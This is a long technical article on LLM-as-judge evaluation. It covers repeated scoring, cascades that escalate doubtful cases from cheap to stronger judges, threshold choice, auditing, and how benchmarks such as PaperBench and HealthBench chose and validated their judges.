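|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, once | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight times | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight times | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight times | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the evaluator requested them together and paid for the input text once. Most of the improvement came from the first three scores.

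Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer in maths, raised GPT-5.4 mini to 81.5%, matching eight rounds of the full model at about a quarter of the cost. The smallest model, nano, stayed nearly 8 points behind mini even when both scored eight times. The formula would predict such a gap if nano makes more errors that repeat from call to call.

Part of the gain from repetition probably comes from breaking ties. When GPT-5.4 scored each answer once, answers tied for first place on 20.4% of the questions, and every tie counted as an error. With eight scores per answer, ties fell to 4.5%. An evaluator who asks the judge to compare answers directly avoids many of these ties and may gain less from repeated judgments.

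Saha and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among many answers. Their method gives more calls to answers whose scores vary more. Suppose one answer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, another's have one of 2, and the evaluator can make 34 calls. Splitting the calls equally gives standard errors of 0.12 and 0.49. Giving two calls to the first answer and 32 to the second reduces the larger error to 0.35, though the smaller one rises to 0.35 as well.

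The method first makes about 20 calls per answer to estimate these variations, since the evaluator doesn't know them in advance. The researchers tested it on 1,000 answers with two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano. With 50,000 calls, the method's largest error in any answer's score was about the same as when 100,000 calls were divided equally among the answers.

However, they measured error as the distance from the judge's own average score, not from a human rating. The method estimates that average more cheaply, which is useful only if the average is worth knowing. It also starts from far more calls than most evaluators make. At the average fees in Li, Miao and colleagues' comparison, 50 separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini for each of 1,000 answers would cost $19.50, while one call to GPT-6 per answer would cost $12.18.

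## Cheap judges first, stronger judges for doubtful cases

In a cascade, a cheap judge rules on every output first, and the evaluator passes only the doubtful ones to a stronger judge.

### Two thresholds

The cheap judge estimates the probability that each output is correct. The evaluator sets two thresholds for this probability, accepting outputs above the upper one and rejecting those below the lower one. The evaluator escalates the outputs in between to the stronger judge, whose verdict is final.

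Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that no other rule based on the cheap judge's probability gives a better trade-off between false passes, false fails and strong checks. The proof assumes that the stronger judge is always right and that the cheap judge's probabilities are accurate. If w is the probability that an output is correct, the evaluator has three options, each with an expected cost:

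- accepting costs (1 − w) × the harm of a false pass
- rejecting costs w × the harm of a false fail
- escalating costs the stronger judge's fee

Suppose the fee is 1.2 cents, a false pass costs 24 cents and a false fail costs 6 cents. Accepting is then cheapest when w is above 95%, and rejecting is cheapest when w is below 20%. At a w of 60%, accepting would cost 9.6 cents on average, rejecting 3.6 cents and escalating 1.2 cents. If both kinds of mistake cost less than 2.4 cents, the evaluator would never escalate, because even deciding by coin toss would cost less on average than the fee.

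The cheap judge needs to be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the outputs it gives an 80% chance of being correct should be correct. It also needs to be informative, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, so its probabilities should often be close to 0 or 1. If 95% of a model's outputs are correct, a judge that gives every output a 95% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which outputs to escalate.

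A judge can be accurate overall and still be confident when it is wrong. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro is more accurate than JEV, but Li, Miao and colleagues found that it was at least 90% confident in 68% of its errors, compared with 12% for JEV. A cascade that accepted Gemini's verdicts at that confidence level would keep about two-thirds of its errors. JEV's confidence is also unreliable on some tasks. When JEV judged general replies with no source to check them against, it was barely better than chance, yet its confidence averaged 91% and was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

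### Errors the stronger judge never sees

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 5% of them bad, and a cheap judge rejects 70% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge accepts | 150 | 9,025 | 9,175 |
| Cheap judge rejects | 350 | 475 | 825 |

If the evaluator escalates only the rejections, 825 outputs go to the stronger judge. GPT-4.1 mini costs an average of $0.39 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 costs $12.18, so the cascade costs about $14. Sending everything to GPT-6 would cost about $122.

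The cheap judge passes 150 bad outputs, so however good the stronger judge is, it never receives them. The cheap judge alone would have put the failure rate at 8.25%, which is too high. A perfect second judge would clear the 475 good outputs and confirm the 350 bad ones, giving a rate of 3.5%, which is too low because the cascade corrects false fails but not false passes. The cascade saves $108 but misses 150 bad outputs that a perfect judge would have caught, so it is worth using only if each miss does less than about 72 cents of harm.

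Escalating the cheap judge's least confident acceptances too would catch more bad outputs, provided its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. If the 1,000 least confident acceptances contained 100 of the 150 bad outputs, escalating them would raise the total cost to about $26 and leave 50 bad outputs undetected.

### Auditing accepted outputs

An evaluator who never checks confident acceptances can't tell how many of them are wrong, but can estimate the number by auditing a random sample. Suppose people check 500 of the 9,175 accepted outputs and find eight bad ones. At that rate, 1.6%, about 147 of the accepted outputs are bad. Adding them to the 350 confirmed failures gives a failure rate of 5.0%, even though most of the 147 remain unidentified.

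The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 290 bad outputs. If the audit had found none, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the cascade had missed at most about 55 bad outputs.

At $5 per label, this audit costs $2,500. GPT-6 could do it for about $6, but so few of the accepted outputs are bad that its own errors would distort the estimate. If it wrongly rejected 2% of good outputs, it would flag about ten good outputs along with the eight bad ones, more than doubling the estimate. People could recheck those 18 for $90, but they would miss the bad outputs that both judges accept.

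Kiyani and colleagues also use random checks to adjust the thresholds. Suppose the evaluator wants to accept no more than 5% of wrong outputs without a check by the stronger judge. The upper threshold moves up each time the stronger judge finds a wrong output above it, and moves down by a step one-nineteenth as large each time the judge finds one below it. These steps balance when 5% of the wrong outputs lie above the threshold. If the random checks cover only one in 20 confident acceptances, each checked acceptance counts 20 times.

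This method keeps both error rates close to their targets without assuming anything about the outputs or the cheap judge, though it needs more strong checks when the cheap judge is less decisive. In one test, a model solved 44.2% of Sudoku puzzles with a strong check after every step and 33.6% with cheap checks alone. With the adjustable thresholds, it solved 43.1% and needed 46% fewer strong checks. On the hardest maths problems, where the cheap check was less decisive, cutting strong checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%.

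### JEV first, GPT-6 second

Li, Miao and colleagues tested a cascade on pairs of answers. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. If JEV gave one answer a probability of at least 90%, they kept JEV's choice. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing JEV's verdict.

On 1,610 pairs, the cascade escalated 31% and was right 93.4% of the time, 0.9 percentage points more than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The researchers then ran it on 570 pairs from two new, harder sets, choosing a stricter threshold for each set. It escalated 74% of these pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% at 76% of the cost.

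| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New: knowledge, maths, code and instructions (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| New: JudgeBench pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

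The cascade saved most of the fee where JEV was already good but little where JEV was weak, because there it kept GPT-6's accuracy by calling GPT-6 most of the time.

A cascade can beat its stronger judge if the cheap judge is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong. But some of the gain on RewardBench may come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels, since the researchers' manual recheck favoured GPT-6.

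The choice of cheap judge affects both the cascade's accuracy and its total cost. With GPT-4.1 mini in JEV's place, the cascade stayed within a point of GPT-6 but cost 62% as much as GPT-6 alone on RewardBench and 98% as much on JudgeBench. At the threshold needed to protect accuracy, GPT-4.1 mini settled only 48% of the RewardBench pairs and 8% of the JudgeBench pairs. The cheap judge settled 92% in the example with 10,000 outputs, so the $14 estimate may be too low for difficult work. Cascades with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS were cheaper but lost 4.4 and 7.4 points on JudgeBench.

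Misleading style also makes the cascade less reliable. When JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs if the better answer was more elaborately written, and on 7.9% if the worse answer was more elaborately written. These errors stay in the cascade unless the evaluator sets a much stricter confidence threshold.

### Choosing a threshold from a few labels

To choose a threshold, the evaluator runs both judges on some labelled cases and simulates the cascade at several thresholds. One rule is to pick the cheapest threshold that loses no more than two points of accuracy compared with the stronger judge. In simulations by Li, Miao and colleagues, thresholds chosen this way lost more than two points on the pairs not used to choose them in 40% to 50% of trials, because a small sample can make a poor threshold look acceptable.

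A safer rule allows for sampling error. For each labelled case, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator requires

mean of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02

where n is the number of labelled cases. On 100 pairs from one of the new sets, a threshold of 90% lost exactly two points, which the obvious rule allows. The left-hand side was −0.043, however, so the researchers moved to 95%, which lost nothing. With about 100 labels, the safer rule reduced the chance of losing more than two points to about 5%.

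The labelled cases also have to come from the work the judge will do. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the obvious rule gave a threshold of 70% from 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. The cascade did well on RewardBench but lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. In the simulations, setting a separate threshold for each benchmark with the safer rule cut the chance of losing more than two points to below 1%.

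### When the stronger judge repeats the error

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report less encouraging results on accuracy in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared JEV with three inexpensive language models on nine sets of human judgments, on material including chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues. From each of the seven sets that used rating scales, they took JEV's 12 most confident errors. The language models repeated JEV's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it in 95%.

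The researchers then simulated cascades with JEV as the first judge. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no cascade using the inexpensive models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. With the more expensive models, the largest gain over the best single judge in either price range was 1.7 points. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade tuned to match the best language model cost less than half as much as that model, though it was up to 1.8 points less accurate on new items. On the essays it saved nothing, because JEV was about as confident in its wrong ratings as in its right ones.

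A simple identity explains why accuracy gains are hard to get. Call a case "kept" if the cheap judge's verdict stands. On all other cases, the cascade and the stronger judge give the same verdict, so

cascade's accuracy − stronger judge's accuracy = share of cases kept × (cheap judge's accuracy on kept cases − stronger judge's accuracy on kept cases)

In one simulation with ratings of assistant replies, the cascade kept 301 of JEV's 352 verdicts and sent the other 51 cases to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini was right on 43% of those 51 and JEV on 14%, so the cascade raised accuracy from JEV's 48.6% to 52.8%. Gemini alone scored higher, at 54.3%, because it was also more accurate than JEV on the 301 cases the cascade left to JEV (56.1% compared with 54.5%).

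The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they use different baselines. Rao and Callison-Burch compare each cascade with the best single judge, while Li, Miao and colleagues compare theirs with GPT-6, which was not their most accurate judge. Across the three main benchmarks, the best single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.1%, and a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 scored 91.2% at a much lower cost.

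The judges and the material also differed. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested no flagship model, and their ground truth was mostly human ratings. Where several people had rated the same item, they disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors. On most sets, JEV and the language models also gave lower ratings than people did, possibly because the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. A stronger judge with the same instructions would not correct that.

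Shared errors are one reason a cascade can cost less than using the stronger judge throughout without being less accurate. If the stronger judge would have repeated the cheap judge's mistake, escalating the case would not have corrected it. But an audit by that stronger judge would also miss the mistake. The models that repeated 96% of JEV's most confident errors would have approved those same errors as auditors, so at least part of an audit needs human labels or another source of ground truth.

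### A guarantee of human agreement

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a cascade of judges that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. If no judge is confident enough, the cascade gives no verdict, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

The evaluator chooses a target, such as 85% agreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. People label about 500 comparisons. For each judge, the evaluator starts with a very strict confidence threshold and gradually lowers it, each time calculating an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons that pass. The evaluator stops before this limit exceeds 15%. Suppose 200 of the labelled comparisons pass a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, and the upper limit, at 90% confidence, is about 13%, so the threshold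 is acceptable.

The researchers measured each judge's confidence by prompting it five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaging the probabilities. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. A cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a target of 85% agreement judged 63.2% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of those. The cascade met its target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the guarantee.

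With five prompts per judge, the cascade cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one prompt per judge, it cost 65.5% as much as GPT-4 and judged 60.9% of the comparisons. With a lower target of 80%, it cost 21.5% as much and judged 77.6%. The models are now old, so the method matters more than these savings.

The guarantee covers agreement with human preferences, not correctness. It is also an average over the cases that received a verdict. These were easier cases, since people agreed with one another on them more often than on the rest, so scoring a model on them alone could be misleading. The guarantee held when Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on some models' answers and tested them on other models' answers, but all the answers came from the same dataset. Much newer generators could be a harder test, because judges miss more of the errors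 that better generators make.

The method also requires the judge to disagree with people less often as its confidence rises. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this pattern weakens when a judge picks the best of many answers, because it has to divide its probability among all of them. In their remedy, the judge first draws up a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then either picks from it or gives no verdict. If the shortlist contains the preferred answer 90% of the time and the final pick is right in 90% of those cases, agreement is at least 81%.

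A stronger judge may not help if the cheap one is uncertain because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and judges again. If it is still uncertain, it refers the case to a person.

### Estimating an average score

A cascade sorts individual outputs, but an evaluator who needs only a model's average score can accept some wrong verdicts, as long as a random sample shows how large the errors are on average. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how to divide a budget between a weak and a strong rater when estimating that average. The strong rater can be a better model or a person.

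The weak rater scores every output, and the strong rater scores a random sample. If the strong rater has a probability π of scoring an output, each output it does score contributes

weak score + (strong score − weak score) / π

and each of the others contributes only its weak score. The average of these contributions is an unbiased estimate of the strong rater's average. With the same π for every output, this is close to prediction-powered inference, but the method also uses the two fees to choose π. Let V be the variance of the strong scores and E the mean squared difference between the strong and weak scores. The best fixed rate is

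π = √[(weak fee / strong fee) × E / (V − E)]

If E is close to or larger than V, the whole budget should go to the strong rater.

This can happen even with a judge that is useful for sorting. In the example with 10,000 outputs, assume the stronger judge is always right. V is then 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The cheap judge is wrong on 625 outputs, so E is 0.0625, and its raw verdicts are not worth using. The evaluator can improve them by converting them to probabilities. A rejected output has a 42% chance of being bad (350 of 825), and an accepted one has a 1.6% chance (150 of 9,175). With these probabilities as the weak scores, E falls to 0.035 and the best rate is about 30%. The evaluation then costs about 10% less than using the stronger judge alone for the same precision.

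The evaluator can save more by varying the rate between groups of outputs. The best rate for each group is proportional to the typical size of the weak rater's error there, up to 100%. In this example, the stronger judge should score about 79% of the rejected outputs and 20% of the accepted ones, which cuts the cost by about a third. The sorting cascade sent it all the rejected outputs and none of the accepted ones, which would leave the false passes uncorrected in an average score.

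In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates first. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. The weak rater was a small Gemma model, and the strong rater was the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts. When they took the error rates from comparisons between other models, they needed about 40% of the budget that the strong rater alone would have required for the same precision. The improvement was smaller when they estimated the rates by using the strong rater on the first 200 examples.

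A fixed sampling rate gave most of the benefit. Varying the rate helped much more when the researchers kept only the prompts on which the weak rater was most or least certain, which clearly separated easy cases from hard ones. Gemini's verdicts were the target in this test, so the method lowers the cost of reproducing Gemini's average score, including any bias Gemini has.

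## How published evaluations choose their judges

The savings from a cascade and the value of a single judge both depend on error rates that the evaluator has to measure. Some published evaluations compare several candidate judges with people before choosing one. Others choose a judge first and check it afterwards, sometimes on only one model's answers.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of whether agents can reproduce published AI research. Agents had to write code from scratch that repeated the experiments in each of 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference. The researchers ran the code on a fresh machine, and a judge then checked the code and its results against a rubric.

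Each rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the code reproduces the paper's main contributions. This splits into smaller requirements, which split again until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements. The judge passes or fails each one, and the score for every larger requirement is the weighted average of its parts' scores. For example, a requirement with two parts, weighted 3 and 1, scores 75% if the code meets only the first.

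Experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers looked for a model to do it. They built a separate test, JudgeEval, from partial reproductions of five papers. People graded these against the rubrics, and five OpenAI models then graded the same requirements.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 48% | 0.49 | None |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
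| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. Their main experiment had six agents make three attempts at each of the 20 papers. Grading all 360 attempts costs about $24,000 with o3-mini and $299,000 with o1. They estimated that a human expert would cost about $1,200 per paper.

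The judge scored highest on requirements it could check directly. Its F1 score was 0.94 on whether the results matched the paper's and 0.82 on whether the code had run, but only 0.72 on whether the code was correct, which it had to decide by reading the code.

PaperBench's judge, o3-mini, scored lowest of the six agents it graded on reproducing papers. It scored 2.6%, compared with 13.2% for o1 and 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reproducing a paper takes hours of planning and tool use, and o3-mini often struggled with its tools. But a judge that checks one requirement at a time needs neither skill. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, o3-mini also served as a judge, and it agreed with people better than the other judges did on summaries of medical records.

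JudgeEval covers too few papers to show whether o3-mini grades some agents more leniently than others, which could change the agents' ranking. Starace and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than an expert.

A better judge might need a less detailed rubric. When o3-mini graded whole branches of one rubric at once, the cost fell tenfold and the submission's score barely changed. The researchers saw worse results in other cases, but they expect this method to become more practical as judges improve.

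### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the replies, and GPT-4.1 decides whether each reply meets them. OpenAI then compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 score of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did physicians' agreement with one another.

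Borgohain and Mariathas also examined 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but not when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

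Some of GPT-4.1's apparent errors are therefore verdicts that another physician would have agreed with. A stronger judge could not correct these, and an evaluator who checks judges against a single physician's verdicts may be unable to tell a good judge from a slightly better one.

GPT-4.1 also scored its own answers, so it was not stronger than everything it judged. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists GPT-4.1 and o3 as the two models whose answers beat those of physicians.

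The same overlap exists in HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark based on clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. Its recommended judge is GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). In *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, Becker's reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. Criteria written by physicians limit the effect of a judge's bias, but a slight bias on borderline criteria would be enough to produce a lead of 1.1 points. Such a bias is less likely to explain the 59.0 that GPT-5.4 scored in OpenAI's version for clinicians.

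### Clinicians in Rwanda

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) used judges that were mostly newer than the models they scored, and the results were much less encouraging. Rwandan community health workers wrote requests for clinical advice, and both local clinicians and five models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, answered them.

Six other Rwandan clinicians rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as likelihood of harm and understanding of local conditions. Each answer had two raters, who discussed any scores more than a point apart. Five judges then rated the same answers. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected rating was within 0.2 points of theirs.

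| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

Claude cost about 12 cents per answer and a clinician cost $9.17, 75 times as much. MedGemma, a smaller model specialised in medicine, matched the clinicians on more criteria than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

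A judge can meet this standard and still be unreliable on individual answers, because the standard compares average ratings. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The judges therefore agreed more with each other than with the clinicians.

Demographic bias was the clearest example. Almost every judge gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding it, while the clinicians found some answers biased. Combining the judges into juries helped only a little. The best jury matched the clinicians on five criteria, using weights that Williams and colleagues had chosen to fit the same clinicians' ratings.

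The judges may have lacked information more than ability. Their prompt contained the rubric and four examples, but no Rwandan guidelines or facts about local conditions. Williams and colleagues think adding these might narrow the gap, though they did not test this. The clinicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because clinicians favoured answers written by clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured models from its own family.

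Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those of HealthBench, where the older GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. In HealthBench, the judge answers yes or no to whether a reply contains something specific, such as the right dose of a drug. In Rwanda, the judge rated broad qualities on a five-point scale. The form of the rubric may therefore have mattered more than the strength of the judge, although the two studies also differed in setting and in what they counted as a match.

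### RAND's comparison of grading methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of giving a judge a rubric:

- The judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt.
- A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- The judge checks one item at a time.
- A model splits the rubric into smaller criteria with different weights.
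- A program searches for the prompt that works best on invented examples.

They tested these methods on material that experts had already scored: school essays, replies to harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench, answers to specialised biology questions, and records of agents trying to order DNA. The table shows how far each judge's scores were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of the scale, when the judge had the whole rubric in one prompt.

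| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 11.4% | 15.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.5% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% | 14.6% | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 13.3% | 26.3% | 6.0% |

Both full-size OpenAI models beat their mini versions on everything except the essays, where GPT-4.1 mini was slightly better than GPT-4.1. Most of these differences are small. A bad prompt hurt performance much more than a smaller judge did. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 9.8% to 43.6% when a model had rewritten the rubric, and to 46.9% with the automatic search.

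Checking one item at a time seemed to help weaker judges. On the biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. Only Haiku's improvement was clearly larger than the margin of error.

Dev and colleagues also asked a few non-experts to grade some of the material. Their average errors were 15.9% on the essays and 18.7% on the biology answers, both higher than GPT-4.1's. In the strictest analysis, the difference was statistically significant only for the essays. Grading with GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as grading with these people.

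The study does not cover judges weaker than the generator, since schoolchildren wrote the essays and the small Mistral 7B wrote the biology answers. The average error on HarmBench also doesn't show how many harmful replies the judge mistook for refusals, which is the most important figure for a safety evaluation.

### Judges that are not clearly stronger

Several other evaluations from 2026 used judges with no clear advantage over the models they scored. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, the small GPT-5.4-mini judged assistants that work with doctors, patients and medical records. It agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. On items about hallucination and safety, agreement was 96.4% in English and 95.2% in Chinese.

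All of these items came from GLM-5's answers, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for other models. An agreement rate also cannot show how many unsafe answers the judge accepted.

*MedRealMM* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 as judges of Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model from a different developer. GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement was 0.81 with physicians, 0.89 with Gemini and 0.87 with Kimi. It agreed less with physicians on criteria that reward good content (0.77) than on those that penalise errors (0.92), apparently because physicians gave credit more readily. The other two judges showed the same pattern, so a jury of all three would probably still be too strict.

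A check may also cover only part of a benchmark. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of verdicts, while individual physicians averaged 92.3% in a similar test. But the researchers checked the judge only on real cases, not on the benchmark's standardised scenarios.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and uses physicians' grades of model responses as the standard for checking automated judges. Two physicians grading the same response agreed on only 75.6% of criteria before the researchers settled their disagreements, so small differences between judges are hard to measure.

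A judge can also rank models correctly and still give misleading scores. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to 413 business problems. DeepSeek v4-Pro then graded the same answers and ranked the models in the same order, but it overrated the best and underrated the worst. On a scale of 1 to 5, it gave the best model, Claude Fable 5, an average of 4.54, compared with the experts' 4.14, and the worst, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with 3.04. If the pass mark were 3, Mistral Large would pass under the experts' grades but fail under the judge's.

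DeepSeek's rankings of the answers agreed with an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other. Evaluators often defend a judge with this kind of comparison, but here it did not reveal that the judge's scores were too spread out.

### Advice for developers

Hamel Husain's AI Evals FAQ recommends starting with the most capable judge, but it also tells developers that they can usually use the same model to do a task and to judge it. One reason is that judging is a different and much narrower task. For example, a customer service model has to write a whole reply, while its judge may only have to decide whether the reply states the refund deadline.

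The guide accepts that models can be biased towards their own outputs, but argues that what matters is whether the verdicts match human labels. It tells developers to measure the judge's true positive and true negative rates on labelled outputs set aside for testing, and to try another model if the results are poor. Adding a second provider takes considerable work in some companies, so the guide does not recommend it without a specific reason.

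The reason to use a different model as the judge is that a model can repeat its own errors when it judges its own answers. Such errors made Claude 3.5 Sonnet a poor judge of its own answers on JudgeBench, where it had to work out the solution to judge them. A judge that looks for a refund deadline only has to read the reply and the company's policy. The guide's advice is therefore reasonable for narrow checks but riskier for judging whether a difficult answer is correct.

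Human labels can reveal shared errors, but only if the test includes enough wrong outputs. If a judge catches nine of ten wrong outputs, its measured true negative rate is 90%, but the 95% interval is about 55% to almost 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval is about 82% to 95%. A developer whose model is right 95% of the time would have to label about 2,000 random outputs to find 100 wrong ones.

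When Arnal and colleagues wrote their business problems, they checked that each was hard enough by having Claude Haiku 4.5 answer it and a Gemini Flash model grade the answer. They took the more cautious approach of using models from two developers to avoid self-preference. Dev and colleagues say less about which model to choose, but they advise evaluators to start with the whole rubric in one prompt and to check the judge against experts before using it.

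### When a benchmark replaces its judge

Starace and colleagues expect PaperBench's scores to become more reliable as better judges appear. But replacing a judge changes the scores even if the models being tested stay the same. *When Rubrics Fail* regraded one set of HealthBench results with GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. The results from GPT-4.1 and Gemini differed significantly, and all three judges agreed on only 37.7% of pairs of answers.

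*MedPsy* (2026) also used three judges on HealthBench. CompassJudger, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to judge, always gave the highest scores, and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS always gave the lowest, but the ranking of the evaluated models hardly changed. Changing the judge may therefore shift the scores without affecting the ranking.

Changing a benchmark's judge can make progress look like decline. Suppose the first judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 32% of wrong ones. A model with a true score of 60% then gets an observed score of 69.8%. A better judge later replaces the first, still accepting 95% of correct outputs but only 10% of wrong ones. A new model with a true score of 66% gets an observed score of 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.10, or 66.1%, so it appears almost four points worse than the older model even though its true score is six points higher.

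The evaluator can correct this by having the new judge grade the old model's outputs, if they were saved. The old model then scores 61.0%, and the new one is correctly ahead by about five points. The evaluator has to pay for the grading again, which for PaperBench's main experiment would be another $24,000 at o3-mini's price.

An evaluation can instead keep its old judge. The instructions for Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection, are to score all the models being compared with the same judge, and they name the exact release of o3-mini that Starace and colleagues used. This version runs in two steps, and the same setting selects the agent in the first and the judge in the second. A user who enters the new model's name both times would have that model grade its own work.

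Hisada and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of verdicts change when an unchanged judge grades the same responses again.

Comparisons over time can be unfair even with a perfectly consistent judge, because judges tend to miss more of the errors that better models make. If the first judge in the example accepted 50% of the newer model's wrong outputs instead of 32%, that model would score 79.7%, and the benchmark would show an improvement of ten points instead of six. Regrading old outputs with a new judge does not solve this if the new judge is also more lenient with better models. To check for this leniency, the evaluator needs human labels for some outputs from both the old and new models.
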